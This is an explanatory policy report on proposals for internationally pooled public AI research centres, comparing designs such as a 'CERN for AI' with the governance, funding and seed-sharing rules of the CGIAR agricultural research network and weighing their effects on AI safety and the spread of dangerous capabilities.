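# Internationally pooled public AI research centres: their effects on safety and on the spread of dangerous capabilities

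## What an internationally pooled AI research centre would be

An internationally pooled public AI research centre is a non-profit body, funded jointly by several governments or donors, that does AI research for general use. Think tanks, university groups and official commissions have proposed such centres since at least 2021, largely because advanced AI needs computers that few countries can afford alone. No such centre yet works at the technical frontier. Most proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. A less familiar precedent is CGIAR, a donor-funded network of crop research centres that gives away the crop varieties it breeds. AI centres modelled on CGIAR could provide safety research and useful tools to countries that cannot pay for their own, but they could also spread dangerous capabilities to people who lack them. Which effect would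 be larger is an open question.

### Models, weights and open release

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written out by programmers. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking permission or train it further to change its behaviour. Many companies therefore keep the file on their own servers and sell access through an API, a connection over which customers send requests and receive answers. The company can then refuse a request, log it or close the customer's account.

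In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and gives up those controls. Downloaded copies also run without any filters that were on the company's servers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls open release the strongest kind of wide access because nobody can undo it, but says it also brings the most risk of abuse.

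Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. How much a release contributes to it depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. For example, if a centre publishes a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the release adds almost no risk when textbooks and other downloadable models explain it equally well, but adds the full risk when no other tool can. A model that is risky to release one year can therefore add almost no risk two years later, and a centre some way behind the frontier (the highest capability any model has reached) can release more at low marginal risk than a centre at the frontier. One weakness of this measure is that ten releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, while each developer can cite the other nine to justify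 its own.

### CERN and CGIAR

Elliot Jones, in a 2024 essay for Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, describes how CERN works. Twenty-three member states fund it. Each state sends two delegates to the governing council, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has only one vote. The council decides by simple majority. CERN mainly provides machines that are too expensive for any one country. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build.

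CGIAR began in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, with support from the World Bank and two United Nations bodies. According to SAIFood's *CGIAR From Philanthropy to Global Collaboration*, it started from existing centres, notably one in Mexico, now known for maize and wheat, and the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. It grew to 15 centres, which also study livestock, fisheries, forestry, water and food policy, funded by governments, international agencies and private donors. The centres breed new varieties and distribute germplasm, the seeds or other living plant material from which breeders can develop more varieties. CGIAR calls its results international public goods, meaning that they are open to everyone and one country can use them without leaving less for another. Wheat and rice from the Mexican and Philippine centres drove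 much of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops, with fertiliser and irrigation, through developing countries from the 1960s.

### Who pays and votes

People now use "CERN for AI" to describe designs that differ widely in who pays and votes, what the centre makes, and who receives the results.

Some proposals have narrow founding coalitions. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, Stanford University, May 2022) is a blueprint for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which a US national commission had recommended the year before. The United States and "like-minded" allies would fund and govern the institute together, and an American university would house it. One declared aim is to reinforce American leadership in the field. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European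 Union project that outside countries could join later. Researchers at Forethought suggest a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that set up the first global satellite communications network, with benefits for countries that do not join. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two main rivals, the United States and China, back the same laboratory.

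The proposals are less specific about voting than about funding. Juijn and colleagues leave national representation to a follow-up paper. Brundage, who imagines a small but growing coalition of companies and countries, warns that a member with a secret AI project of its own could use its vote to slow the joint one. He suggests requiring broader approval for high-stakes decisions and involving randomly chosen people in some of them, whose only stake would be humanity's continued existence.

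### What the centre makes

A centre that trains frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, would spend most of its budget on computing hardware and buildings. Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their worked estimate of €31.5 billion includes €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, €5 billion for the links between them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. They chose the number of chips to match the leading companies in 2026, so the estimate will go out of date as those companies' computing capacity changes. Their centre would run three to ten research programmes at once, most of them on approaches to trustworthy AI that private firms neglect.

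Joint work on AI applications costs less and causes less alarm. Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground* considers joint projects on climate change, public health and tools for sharing data privately. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how governments can steer AI by controlling chips, mentions a similar idea, a "CERN for AI for Good" that would work on clean energy and medicine.

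Other proposals would confine the centre to safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two institutions that people often confuse. The AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers, give them computing power and engineers, and have them work only on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy, commission or develop advanced AI and distribute it, especially to societies that commercial developers serve poorly.

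A centre restricted to safety work could still spread dangerous capabilities. Its researchers would need some access to the best models to study them, and Ho and colleagues point out that people with access may copy the weights or learn enough to rebuild the model. How much access they need depends on the work. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities through an API. Interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings, requires the weights, though those of an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

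### Who receives the results

The most closed design is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. One highly secure facility would have a monopoly on developing advanced models, and member countries would share the benefits. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has published similar plans. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) would allow states to develop and run very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, as a guide for the lab's operating rules.

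Juijn and colleagues divide their proposed centre into two security tiers. Most research would take place in an open lower tier, protected against amateurs and ordinary opportunistic hackers. Models that cross a risk threshold would move to an upper tier, built to withstand organised criminals and most operations by capable states. If evidence showed that the next generation of models could help design biological weapons, the centre would stop releasing its most capable models and keep only smaller ones in the open tier.

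Much of the protection in Brundage's plan comes from the order of the work. The coalition would first build data centres secure enough to resist the best-equipped governments, then agree on how to scale AI safely, and only then pool its efforts on capability. Last, it would distribute the results through remote access to the strongest model, perhaps with limits on use; freer access to weaker versions; copies inside secured data centres abroad; and open weights, probably for weaker models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds a licensed intermediary in each country, which would offer API access there or adapt the model to local uses.

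The table sets the main designs beside a hypothetical AI network on CGIAR's lines.

| Design | Who pays and votes | What it makes | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: Multilateral AI Research Institute | The US and like-minded allies, jointly | Basic, applied and governance research | Researchers in member countries, under agreed security principles |
| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states and development programmes, with companies as partners | Frontier AI, bought or developed, for underserved users | Underserved societies; perhaps only states that accept safety rules |
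| Ho and colleagues: AI Safety Project | Governments, AI companies and civil society, a few at first | Safety research only | Everyone for safety findings; members for commercial by-products |
| Juijn and colleagues: European CERN for AI | EU, member states and companies; voting rules still open | Frontier models and applications | Everyone for the lower tier; vetted users for the upper |
| Brundage: CERN for AI | A growing coalition of companies and countries, with public input | Security, then safety, then frontier AI | Everyone, mostly through remote access or weaker models |
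| Cass-Beggs and colleagues: joint laboratory | Participating states | The highest-risk AI, under containment | The riskiest systems stay inside |
| Network on CGIAR's lines | Voluntary donors; many semi-independent centres | Research and tools for poor countries | Everyone, free, by default |

### What the agricultural model adds

No published design appears to work out the comparison with CGIAR in full, so it has to be pieced together from literatures on CGIAR and on international AI projects that rarely overlap. Forethought observes that writers on international AGI projects usually compare them to the Manhattan Project or CERN. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) draws its lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Ho and colleagues use CERN, the ITER fusion reactor, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank,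 among others, as models. CGIAR builds AI tools of its own, including a language model for farm advice, but that is different from organising an AI research network like CGIAR.

CGIAR's centres are semi-independent and specialise by crop or region; AI centres might specialise by language, disease or safety problem. This structure looks like a poor fit for frontier training. Juijn and colleagues argue that the chips in a large training run must exchange data so fast that spreding them over every member country would waste public money, and they allow five campuses at most. They also think AI talent is too scarce to spread across many sites. Running a finished model is easier to divide among countries. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, describe laboratories and cloud providers in several countries that pooled computing power to serve Apertus, an open Swiss model. A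 CGIAR-like network would more plausibly adapt, test and run models than train the largest ones. Each centre with a copy of secret weights would also be another place they could be stolen from.

CERN's founding convention provides for contributions from governments, while CGIAR depends on voluntary donations. Foundations can join a network like CGIAR without waiting for a treaty, but they can also leave easily, and donors can restrict their money to particular projects. If an AI research network were funded this way, its safety work would continue only while donors were willing to pay for it.

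CGIAR also exists for users in poor countries, whereas CERN mainly serves physicists. The Frontier AI Collaborative comes closest to CGIAR in this respect. Ho and colleagues suggest that companies may fail such users because their systems may not suit local languages and values, their prices may be too high, and secretive firms may not allow the deep access that local developers need. But Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would help much where education and infrastructure are missing, and they are unsure that a Collaborative would be a better use of development money than the alternatives.

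Free release by default is the feature that matters most for safety, because anyone who wants to withhold a model must show that it is too dangerous to publish. CIGI's laboratory would instead require someone to show that a high-risk system is safe enough to release. When there is little evidence about a model, as will often be the case for a new one, a network that normally releases everything would publish it and CIGI's laboratory would withhold it.

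### Four meanings of "safer"

A safer world can mean one with fewer accidents and fewer misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A pooled centre helps reduce both if developers adopt the methods it finds. Jones lists products that profit-driven companies may undersupply, such as tests of a model's robustness, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias. Giving these away costs little and is mostly harmless, so CGIAR's practice of free release suits them.

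Misuse is a separate problem, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by making chemical weapons or attacking computer networks. Proliferation and marginal risk matter most here. A centre could reduce misuse too, by giving defenders early access or by repairing weak points in critical infrastructure. But Ho and colleagues concede that a model strong enough to protect against dangerous AI is probably strong enough to be dangerous itself.

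Safety can also mean less racing, where developers cut corners because they fear that a rival will beat them. Brundage hopes that one project far ahead of the rest could take its time. However, a pooled centre may just become another competitor. Juijn and colleagues blame the race between companies for careless releases, but the centre they propose is meant to help Europe catch up with the United States and China.

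Finally, some people want a pooled centre to make power less concentrated. Juijn and colleagues fear that between one and five companies could end up deciding how AI develops. A public centre would be an alternative to those companies, unless it became a monopoly itself. Brundage accepts that a badly designed CERN for AI could make concentration much worse, and wants control to be spread widely even where the computers are in one place.

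These aims conflict. If MAGIC worked as planned, it would curb misuse and racing by concentrating extraordinary power in one institution. A network that published all its weights would do nearly the opposite, spreading power widely but making misuse and racing harder to curb. Even modest designs serve only some of the four aims. Ho and colleagues score safety research as doing nothing for geopolitical risk factors, and give joint development and wider access a "maybe".

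### Why the evidence is indirect

There is no direct evidence of a pooled centre's effects, because no such centre has yet spent some years working at the frontier and there is no way to estimate what would have happened without it. The case therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, and each kind fits some meanings of safety better than others.

CGIAR's history shows how donors affect a research network over half a century, and the law on sharing seeds shows what conditions a donor can attach to something that copies itself. Studies of the Green Revolution measure how far free technology spread and whom it helped or hurt, but they reveal little about deliberate misuse because seeds are poor weapons. Nuclear history is more informative about misuse, because governments shared civilian reactors and training that could also serve a weapons programme. However, fissile material is scarce and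 hard to make, while copying a model's weights costs almost nothing.

Theory can show when sharing would slow a race and when it would speed one up, if its assumptions about the racers hold. Experiments on open-weight models test fairly directly whether safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) still work once the weights are public, but only for models that already exist. The closest cases, the first public and pooled AI projects, are young, and none has yet had a frontier model to give away.

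## How CGIAR is governed and paid for

CGIAR's 15 centres share a name, a strategy and part of their funding, but each is a separate legal entity with its own board and agreement with its host country. Donors chose this arrangement in 1971, and they and the centres have argued ever since about how much power the network's central bodies should have.

### Founding and growth

CGIAR grew out of crop-breeding work in Mexico and the Philippines that the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations had backed. By the late 1960s the new varieties were producing very large harvests in both countries and in India. In 1969 a commission financed by the World Bank called for better coordination of food and farm research. Officials at the Bank and the two foundations took up the idea and brought together donor governments, aid agencies and development banks. The sponsors were the Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture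 Organization (FAO) and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

The donors wanted to reduce hunger, but they also had Cold War motives. Western governments feared that poor farmers in Asia and Latin America would turn to communism, and saw higher yields as a way to prevent unrest. Host governments had their own aims. India agreed to host a centre for dryland crops when anti-American feeling there was near its peak, partly because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi could present it to voters as international rather than American. An AI network paid for mostly by one bloc would face similar hostility when looking for hosts outside it.

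The network grew from four centres in 1971 to thirteen in 1983 and eighteen a decade later, before mergers and closures brought the number down. Much of this growth came from how the donors took scientific advice. A Technical Advisory Committee of outside experts identified the problems that deserved funding and recommended how to work on them. Dedicated international institutes had succeeded with wheat and rice, so the committee usually recommended creating another institute when it identified a new problem.

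### How a decision is made

A donor first signs an agreement with the World Bank, which holds the common trust fund, and states how freely CGIAR may use the money. CGIAR's central office prepares programmes and a budget, and the Independent Science for Development Council, which now does much of the old advisory committee's work, comments on both. While the budget is being prepared, programme directors invite the centres to propose and price pieces of work, and keep the proposals they rank highest. For 2026 the centres asked for about $400 million, and the programmes had $177 million to give. The CGIAR Board must agree to the budget before the CGIAR Council, where the donors sit, can approve it. The executive managing director, who heads the central office, then signs off each programme's detailed plan, and the chosen centres do the research with their own staff.

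Under CGIAR's System Framework (2026), donors hold up to 15 of the Council's regular votes and developing countries hold five. Up to five more donors can hold temporary seats. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and of donors who give two-thirds of the represented donors' money. Donors who give more than a third of that money can therefore block any proposal put to a vote. A developing country that gives nothing counts only toward the two-thirds of members.

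The Board oversees the central office and the shared programmes. CGIAR's charter (2026), as amended from 15 June 2026, gives seats to the chairs of all the centres' boards and to six independent members. Some centres share a board, so each chair has one vote for every centre he or she represents. A full Board has 21 votes, and a contested decision needs three-quarters of all possible votes, or 16. The centres therefore need the support of at least one independent member to pass a contested decision, and any six votes are enough to block one.

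The centres keep all powers that the charter does not give to the Board. They can raise their own money and leave the network with a year's notice.

### Reform after reform

CGIAR has shifted power from its research centres to central bodies and back several times. In 2010 the centres formed a consortium to represent them jointly, while the donors kept a separate council for the fund. In 2015 the donors' council decided to replace both bodies. IISD (2016), a research institute that reports on international meetings, said the aim was to make decisions faster and more transparent. A new System Council and central board took over in 2016.

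Three years later, in November 2019, the System Council endorsed One CGIAR (CGIAR 2021), the boldest attempt at central control. The plan's main provision would have given the same group of people, called common members, a majority of votes on every centre's board, while the centres stayed legally separate.

That majority lasted less than five years. CGIAR's *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024) describes the retreat to "integrated governance", in which each centre's board would have only two members from the central board and one from its audit committee. But in CGIAR's *Chair’s Summary, 23rd System Council meeting* (2025), the departing Council chair, Juergen Voegele, wrote that the centres did not feel adequately represented, and that building trust among organisations with a history of competing was a huge challenge.

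The reform of June 2026 reversed the arrangement under One CGIAR, in which members of the central board sat on the centres' boards to steer them. The centres' chairs now hold most of the votes on the central board. The central board also appoints its own independent members, a power that used to belong to the donors' Council. The leaders who proposed the change admitted in CGIAR's cover paper to the amendments (2026) that they had not yet settled how the governing bodies should be accountable to one another.

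CGIAR's central board has had four names since 2016, according to CGIAR's own list. Merckx (2026) mentions a risk of "reform fatigue" in *Report from the Integrated Partnership Board Chair to the System Council*. Some of the upheaval probably arises because CGIAR is a voluntary federation, in which no party can permanently settle how it is governed.

### Who chooses what the money is for

CGIAR had about $1 billion in funding in 2024, according to the Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), a critique written with the Food Security Leadership Council. That was less than 1 per cent of the world's spending on agricultural research. Only about a third of CGIAR's funding went to the network as a whole or to its agreed programmes. Donors gave the rest to individual centres, often for projects the donors had picked.

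Donors can give through the trust fund's three channels, called windows, or pay a centre directly, which CGIAR calls bilateral funding. The table gives the amounts forecast for 2026 in CGIAR's financing plan (2025). The figure in the last row is inferred. CGIAR expects $9.7 million from a 2 per cent levy on the money in that row, which implies a total of about $485 million.

| Channel | What the donor chooses | Expected in 2026 | Weight towards a Council seat |
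|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | Nothing; CGIAR allocates it | $104.1 million | Three times its value |
| Window 2 | A programme | $92.5 million | Twice its value |
| Window 3 and bilateral | A centre or a project | About $485 million | Its value |

The weights in the last column give donors an incentive to contribute through Window 1. A donor needs a weighted total of $10 million over three years to qualify for a regular Council seat, so about $3.3 million in Window 1 counts as much as $10 million paid straight to a centre. The same weights apply when the Council counts money in a vote. Most donors still prefer to choose what they pay for, even though this gives them less influence over CGIAR as a whole.

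Donors can earmark money for one area of work within a programme, but only up to half of what they give to the two pooled windows. This limit does not apply to genebanks.

The pooled money is also uncertain. When CGIAR drew up the 2026 budget, it had received $30.6 million, or 14 per cent of the total, including early payments from the Netherlands and the Gates Foundation. The rest was mainly commitments and pledges, which CGIAR discounted by up to 15 per cent depending on how certain they seemed.

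### The loss of American money

The United States had been one of CGIAR's leading funders. Its aid agency, USAID, spent about $150 million a year on agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres, until the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *For the World’s Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026) reports that a soybean laboratory at the University of Illinois, which is not part of CGIAR, closed as a result and laid off 30 people. At CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico, the withdrawal left a $60 million gap, according to its director, Bram Govaerts. CIMMYT has about 1,300 affiliated employees and keeps more than 150,000 distinct types of wheat and maize.

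Chinese scientists, businesses and officials began to visit CIMMYT more often during the year. Mexican officials said publicly that they feared China might ask to move the centre closer to China in return for support. In November 2025 the US State Department told Congress that this would give China valuable data and create weaknesses in the world's food supply, and it promised CIMMYT $32 million. This covered about half of what CIMMYT had lost, for one year. The money came from a fund for countering Chinese influence, and the decision to provide it had little to do with the quality of CIMMYT's wheat. A former USAID official pointed out that nothing guaranteed a second payment.

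Other centres also faced cuts. IFPRI, the food policy institute in Washington, had revenue of $111.9 million in 2024 and budgeted for $92.7 million in 2026, 17 per cent less. Its board backed plans to abolish departments and shrink senior management.

The Council approved the financing plan for 2026–27 during this crisis. It set the pooled budget for 2026 at $221.1 million, 36 per cent below the original 2025 budget of $343.5 million. The original budget had been too optimistic, however, and CGIAR expected to spend only $264.4 million in 2025, so the real drop was about 16 per cent. For 2027, CGIAR assumes that new pooled contributions will stay level.

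The cuts fell unevenly. CGIAR kept the genebanks' budget at $26.5 million but cut the main breeding programme, which carries on the work that made CGIAR famous, from $51.8 million in the original 2025 budget to $21.6 million.

No American delegate appears among the participants in the Council's December 2025 meeting, but by June 2026 the United States was again a voting member. A voluntary network can lose a large donor quickly and regain it almost as quickly, but laboratories and careers take longer to restart.

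### Is the middle too big?

The Crawford Fund, which promotes Australian support for agricultural research, and the Food Security Leadership Council, its American partner, published a critique of CGIAR in June 2026. The leaders who signed it have worked with or supported CGIAR for decades. They call its governance top-heavy, expensive and bad at setting priorities. They argue that the headquarters in southern France costs a great deal and brings no clear benefit. They also think CGIAR has moved away from farm productivity and taken on too many other goals.

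The critics would replace the central organisation with a small team spread across the centres. The team would divide up pooled money, deal with new donors, and set common standards for data, intellectual property and genetic material. Centres would lead on the subjects they know best, and the network would consider merging those with budgets below $50 million. Donors would give at least 75 per cent of their regular contributions as general support, either to CGIAR or to a centre. The critics think the centres fail to work together because they are rewarded for competing, and that a new organisation chart will not change this.

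Renaud Seligmann, the Council's new chair, made the opposite case in CGIAR's summary of its June 2026 meeting. His best example is a plan to sequence the DNA of the 700,000 genebank samples and use AI to search them for traits such as drought resistance. He says no single centre could do this. He also argues that governments want to see results across the whole network, and that CGIAR can set priorities only if some of its money comes without conditions.

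Both sides therefore want fewer earmarks, and disagree mainly about who should spend the freed money. It is unclear from the figures whether the central administration costs too much. Its core functions cost $29.7 million in 2026, which is 13 per cent of the pooled budget but only about 3 per cent of what the whole network received in 2024. The critics have a stronger case against the reorganisations, since three major reforms in ten years have not ended the rivalry between centres.

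A small coordinating team may well be the better way to run crop research, but it would be poorly suited to keeping a dangerous AI model or deciding whether anyone may publish it. Neither party to the argument had reason to consider this.

### Stopping one centre's release

CGIAR is a single case, and there is no similar network with a stronger central body or a treaty behind it for comparison. Its history cannot show how often an AI network would run into the same problems, and it does not show that federations are unable to restrain their members. CGIAR mostly distributes things that everyone wants distributed, so its founders had little reason to create a way to halt distribution in an emergency. Its rules do show how much an AI network would have to add if it copied them.

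A network of 15 AI centres would need a rule before it could stop one centre from publishing the weights of a model that the others thought dangerous. CGIAR's common framework for internal rules, which took effect in January 2026, required approval from every party to the agreement that binds the centres together, so a single reluctant centre could have delayed it. A rule against publishing would also conflict with CGIAR's practice of free release.

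With a rule in place, the Board could order the centre to stop if 16 of its 21 votes were in favour, and the charter obliges centres to comply. If the centre refused, the Board would have to consult the centre's own board, allow reasonable time for a remedy and then go through a dispute procedure before it could withhold money or try to expel the centre. Expulsion requires the agreement of two-thirds of the other centres, or ten out of fourteen, and an expelled centre would keep its staff, computers and copy of the model. The charter also forbids the Board to restrict the money that a centre raises elsewhere, which makes up most of the funding for the network as a whole.

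These steps suit a centre that misspends a grant, because there is time to correct the problem, but they are nearly useless against an irreversible release that can take minutes. The chance that at least one centre publishes its copy rises with the number of centres that hold one.

A recent case suggests that CGIAR treats its members gently in practice. By June 2026, the Landscape Alliance, which joins the forestry and agroforestry centres, had not committed to taking its seat on the new Board. The Council responded by telling the Alliance that it was welcome and encouraging it to take part.

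An AI network that wanted a real veto would probably have to enforce it technically. The central body could keep the only full copy of the weights and let centres work on it remotely, or encrypt the copies so that no centre could open one alone. The centres would have to agree to this before a dangerous model existed. One CGIAR is a discouraging precedent, because common control of the centres' boards collapsed when only budgets and research plans were at stake. Fear of a dangerous model might make AI centres more willing to accept control, but rivalry between their host governments could easily make them less willing.

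### Paying for safety work that nobody sees

Donors can show voters some products of safety research, such as a published test or a free auditing tool, but they have very little to show for guarding model weights, checking other people's results or deciding not to release a model. CGIAR's audit, risk and evaluation functions do comparable work, and their recent budgets give some idea of how a donor-funded network treats such work when money is short.

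| Function | Budget for 2025 | Estimated spending in 2025 | Budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, ethics and internal audit | $3.7 million | $1.8 million | $2.1 million |
| Independent advice and evaluation | $12.5 million | $7.3 million | $9.3 million |
| Communications and advocacy | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Donor relations and business development | $2.5 million | $2.2 million | $3.0 million |

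Compared with the original 2025 budget, CGIAR cut spending on oversight and evaluation and raised it on publicity and fundraising. Compared with actual 2025 spending, all four rose. The first two columns are more telling, because they show that CGIAR spent about half of the $3.7 million it had planned for oversight but all of its communications budget. In June 2026 Merckx was still asking for action on vacancies and gaps in internal audit.

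The donors' own needs have the same effect. According to Voegele's summary, Council members valued the evaluators' evidence but wanted short results and stories they could show their ministers "without caveats". A good safety evaluation consists largely of caveats, and a donor who has to defend spending every year will find it easier to pay for a new AI model than for a study showing that the previous one was harder to control than expected.

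The genebanks, however, are the best evidence that donors will sometimes pay for insurance, especially if someone sets the money aside before the bargaining starts. Most of the stored seeds will be of no use this year, but they are kept because some future disease may make them essential. CGIAR gives the genebanks their agreed sum before it divides the remaining unearmarked money, and it exempts them from its limit on narrow earmarks. The Gates Foundation also earmarked $1.1 million for evaluation and related work in 2026. But genebanks also send out seeds that breeders ask for by name, and they have a constituency that a security team would lack. An AI network would be wise to set aside a fixed sum for safety and security first, rather than a share of whatever arrives.

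### When a large donor leaves

In principles agreed in 2016, long before the cuts of 2025, CGIAR's members warned that abrupt losses of funding undermine research and make it harder to attract and keep the best scientists. CGIAR has a reserve for bad years, but it was forecast to fall from $124.3 million at the start of 2024 to $37.5 million at the end of 2025. In normal circumstances CGIAR may draw it down by no more than $10 million a year to protect programme budgets, and CIMMYT's gap alone was six times that. The Council can allow other uses if pooled funding falls by more than 20 per cent.

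An AI centre would be more vulnerable to funding cuts because its security costs are largely fixed. A crop centre that loses a fifth of its income can plant fewer trials, but an AI centre would have to protect its model weights from capable thieves however little research it did. Security would therefore take a growing share of a shrinking budget just when managers were looking for savings. The centre would also be laying off people who know how its models work, and other laboratories would be glad to hire them.

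CGIAR offers only weak evidence about security. In December 2025, during the funding crisis, the audit committee of IFPRI's board agreed that its chair should recommend a cybersecurity audit for the whole network. This doesn't show that the cuts had made any centre less secure.

The State Department treated Chinese interest in CIMMYT as a security problem, even though the centre's crop collections are open to breeders around the world. A centre holding secret model weights would attract much stronger interest, and if a donor left, a rival government could offer to replace its funding in return for access. The remaining members would then have to find the money themselves, accept the offer or close the centre.

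Under CGIAR's charter, if the central organisation dissolves, its remaining assets, apart from money, go to the centres or to other organisations with similar purposes. That is sensible for an agricultural network's office equipment and databases. But if an AI network had the same clause and its assets included the weights of a dangerous model, copies would go to those organisations when nobody could pay to guard them. An AI network would need to decide at its founding who must delete the weights or take them over, and set aside money to do so.

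## Rules for sharing seeds, and what they would mean for AI models

CGIAR genebanks send breeders wheat seed under a standard contract that governments agreed in 2006. Its negotiators had to attach conditions to something that recipients can multiply, and anyone drafting a licence for model weights faces the same difficulty. But the negotiators were mainly worried about companies claiming seeds as private property and keeping all the profit, and they wrote almost nothing about people who might want to do harm.

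### From common heritage to a treaty

For most of the twentieth century, breeders treated seeds as the common heritage of humankind, which anyone could collect and use. *Crop Genetic Diversity under the CGIAR Lens* (2024), a history of the genebanks, describes how FAO experts in the 1960s came to see farmers' traditional varieties as raw material that was fast disappearing. FAO planned a worldwide network to store them, but CGIAR took it over in the early 1970s. Much of the stored seed came from farmers in poor countries, while the companies best able to turn it into protected commercial varieties were mostly in rich countries.

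In 1983 FAO's members adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources, a non-binding agreement that put the old principle of free exchange in writing. It also covered breeders' newest lines, and several countries with large seed industries would not accept that.

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity rests on the opposite principle. Each state controls access to the genetic resources in its territory, and a collector needs its consent and must agree terms with it. This addresses the complaint that outsiders were taking valuable plants for nothing, but it is awkward for crops, because a modern wheat variety can have ancestors from many countries and a breeder cannot bargain with them all. The Convention also left it unclear who controlled the samples already in genebanks.

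In 1994 CGIAR's centres agreed with FAO to hold their collections in trust for the international community. They promised not to claim ownership of the samples or seek intellectual property rights over them, and to require the same promise from recipients.

In 2001, governments adopted the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, which reconciled sovereignty with free exchange. States keep their sovereign rights but use them to put important crops into a common pool, the Multilateral System, which is open to users everywhere on the same terms. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025), the treaty has 155 parties, and the pool covers 35 crop genera and 29 forage species. Groundnut and soybean are not on the list, though CGIAR sends them out under the same contract as the pooled crops. Eleven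 CGIAR centres placed their collections under the treaty in 2006.

### What a recipient agrees to

The *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* that IPK, a German plant research institute, uses for its genebank follows the 2006 text. Almost anyone can ask for seed. The form has blanks for a name and address, and a recipient can accept the terms by ticking a box on a website. The genebank must respond quickly and charge no more than its minimal costs.

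The recipient may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, and not for chemicals, medicines or other industrial products. Read strictly, this also bars a farmer from taking the seed only to plant it. CGIAR (2025) reports that its evidence helped shape a proposal to allow this.

A recipient may not claim property rights that limit other people's access to the seed, or to its "genetic parts or components", in the form received. A breeder who crosses the seed with other plants can still patent the new variety, because the original sample stays available to everyone else. The rule is less clear when a company isolates and patents one gene from the seed, since lawyers can argue about whether the gene is still in the form received.

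Anyone who passes the seed on must use the same standard contract, which binds the new recipient to the same duties, and must notify the treaty's Governing Body, where the member states meet. After that, the first recipient is not responsible for what the second one does.

The rules are looser for unfinished breeding material. A breeder who has crossed pooled seed but has no variety ready to sell can decide whether to share the cross, and can add conditions, including a price. The contract for sharing the cross must identify the pooled seed it descends from.

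A genebank in one country has little reason to sue a company in another over a packet of seed, so FAO can act for the system as a whole. It can demand information and samples from either side. If negotiation and mediation fail, it can take the dispute to binding arbitration, but no clause requires a recipient to return or destroy the seed.

### When payment is due

A recipient owes money on a new variety that contains pooled seed if other people cannot freely use that variety for research and breeding. The rate is 0.77 per cent of sales, which is 1.1 per cent reduced by 30 per cent.

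Suppose a company breeds a wheat variety from genebank seed, patents it so that rivals cannot breed from it, and sells $10 million of it in a year. The company owes $77,000. If it lets rivals breed from the variety, it owes nothing, although the contract encourages a voluntary payment.

The company can instead pay 0.5 per cent on everything it sells of that crop, for a renewable ten-year period. If its wheat seed sales total $40 million, it would pay $200,000, whether or not the other varieties contain pooled seed. This option costs less only when closed varieties with pooled seed make up more than about 65 per cent of the company's sales of that crop.

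The standard rate therefore works as a charge for shutting others out. An AI centre could copy the idea by charging nothing to developers who publish the models they build on its weights, and taking a share of revenue from those who keep them secret.

### Seven million samples, little money

FAO's *Report on Implementation and Operations of the Multilateral System* (2025) gives a total of more than 7 million samples sent through the system by August 2025, under 116,763 contracts, from providers in 69 countries to recipients in 189. About 10,400 of the contracts were with recipients in countries outside the treaty. CGIAR puts its own share at close to 6.1 million samples since 2007, more than half of them from CIMMYT. Four-fifths went to developing countries and countries with economies in transition.

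Getting money back has been much harder. Benefit-sharing, the treaty's term for returning some of the gains, has fallen short of expectations, according to the Bulletin's summary. In 2013 governments began talks on reform, with higher payments from seed users as a priority. The treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund still makes grants, most recently $11 million for 28 projects, but donors can also pay into it, so the grants don't show how much users have paid. Raising $11 million from users at the standard rate would take about $1.4 billion in sales of varieties that contain pooled seed and are closed to other breeders.

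Part of the explanation is that companies can lawfully avoid owing anything. In many countries, new varieties are usually protected by a plant breeder's right, which generally lets rivals breed from them, so no payment is due. CGIAR thinks the licences CIMMYT grants for its maize hybrids probably trigger no mandatory payment either. Another reason is that new varieties take years to reach the market.

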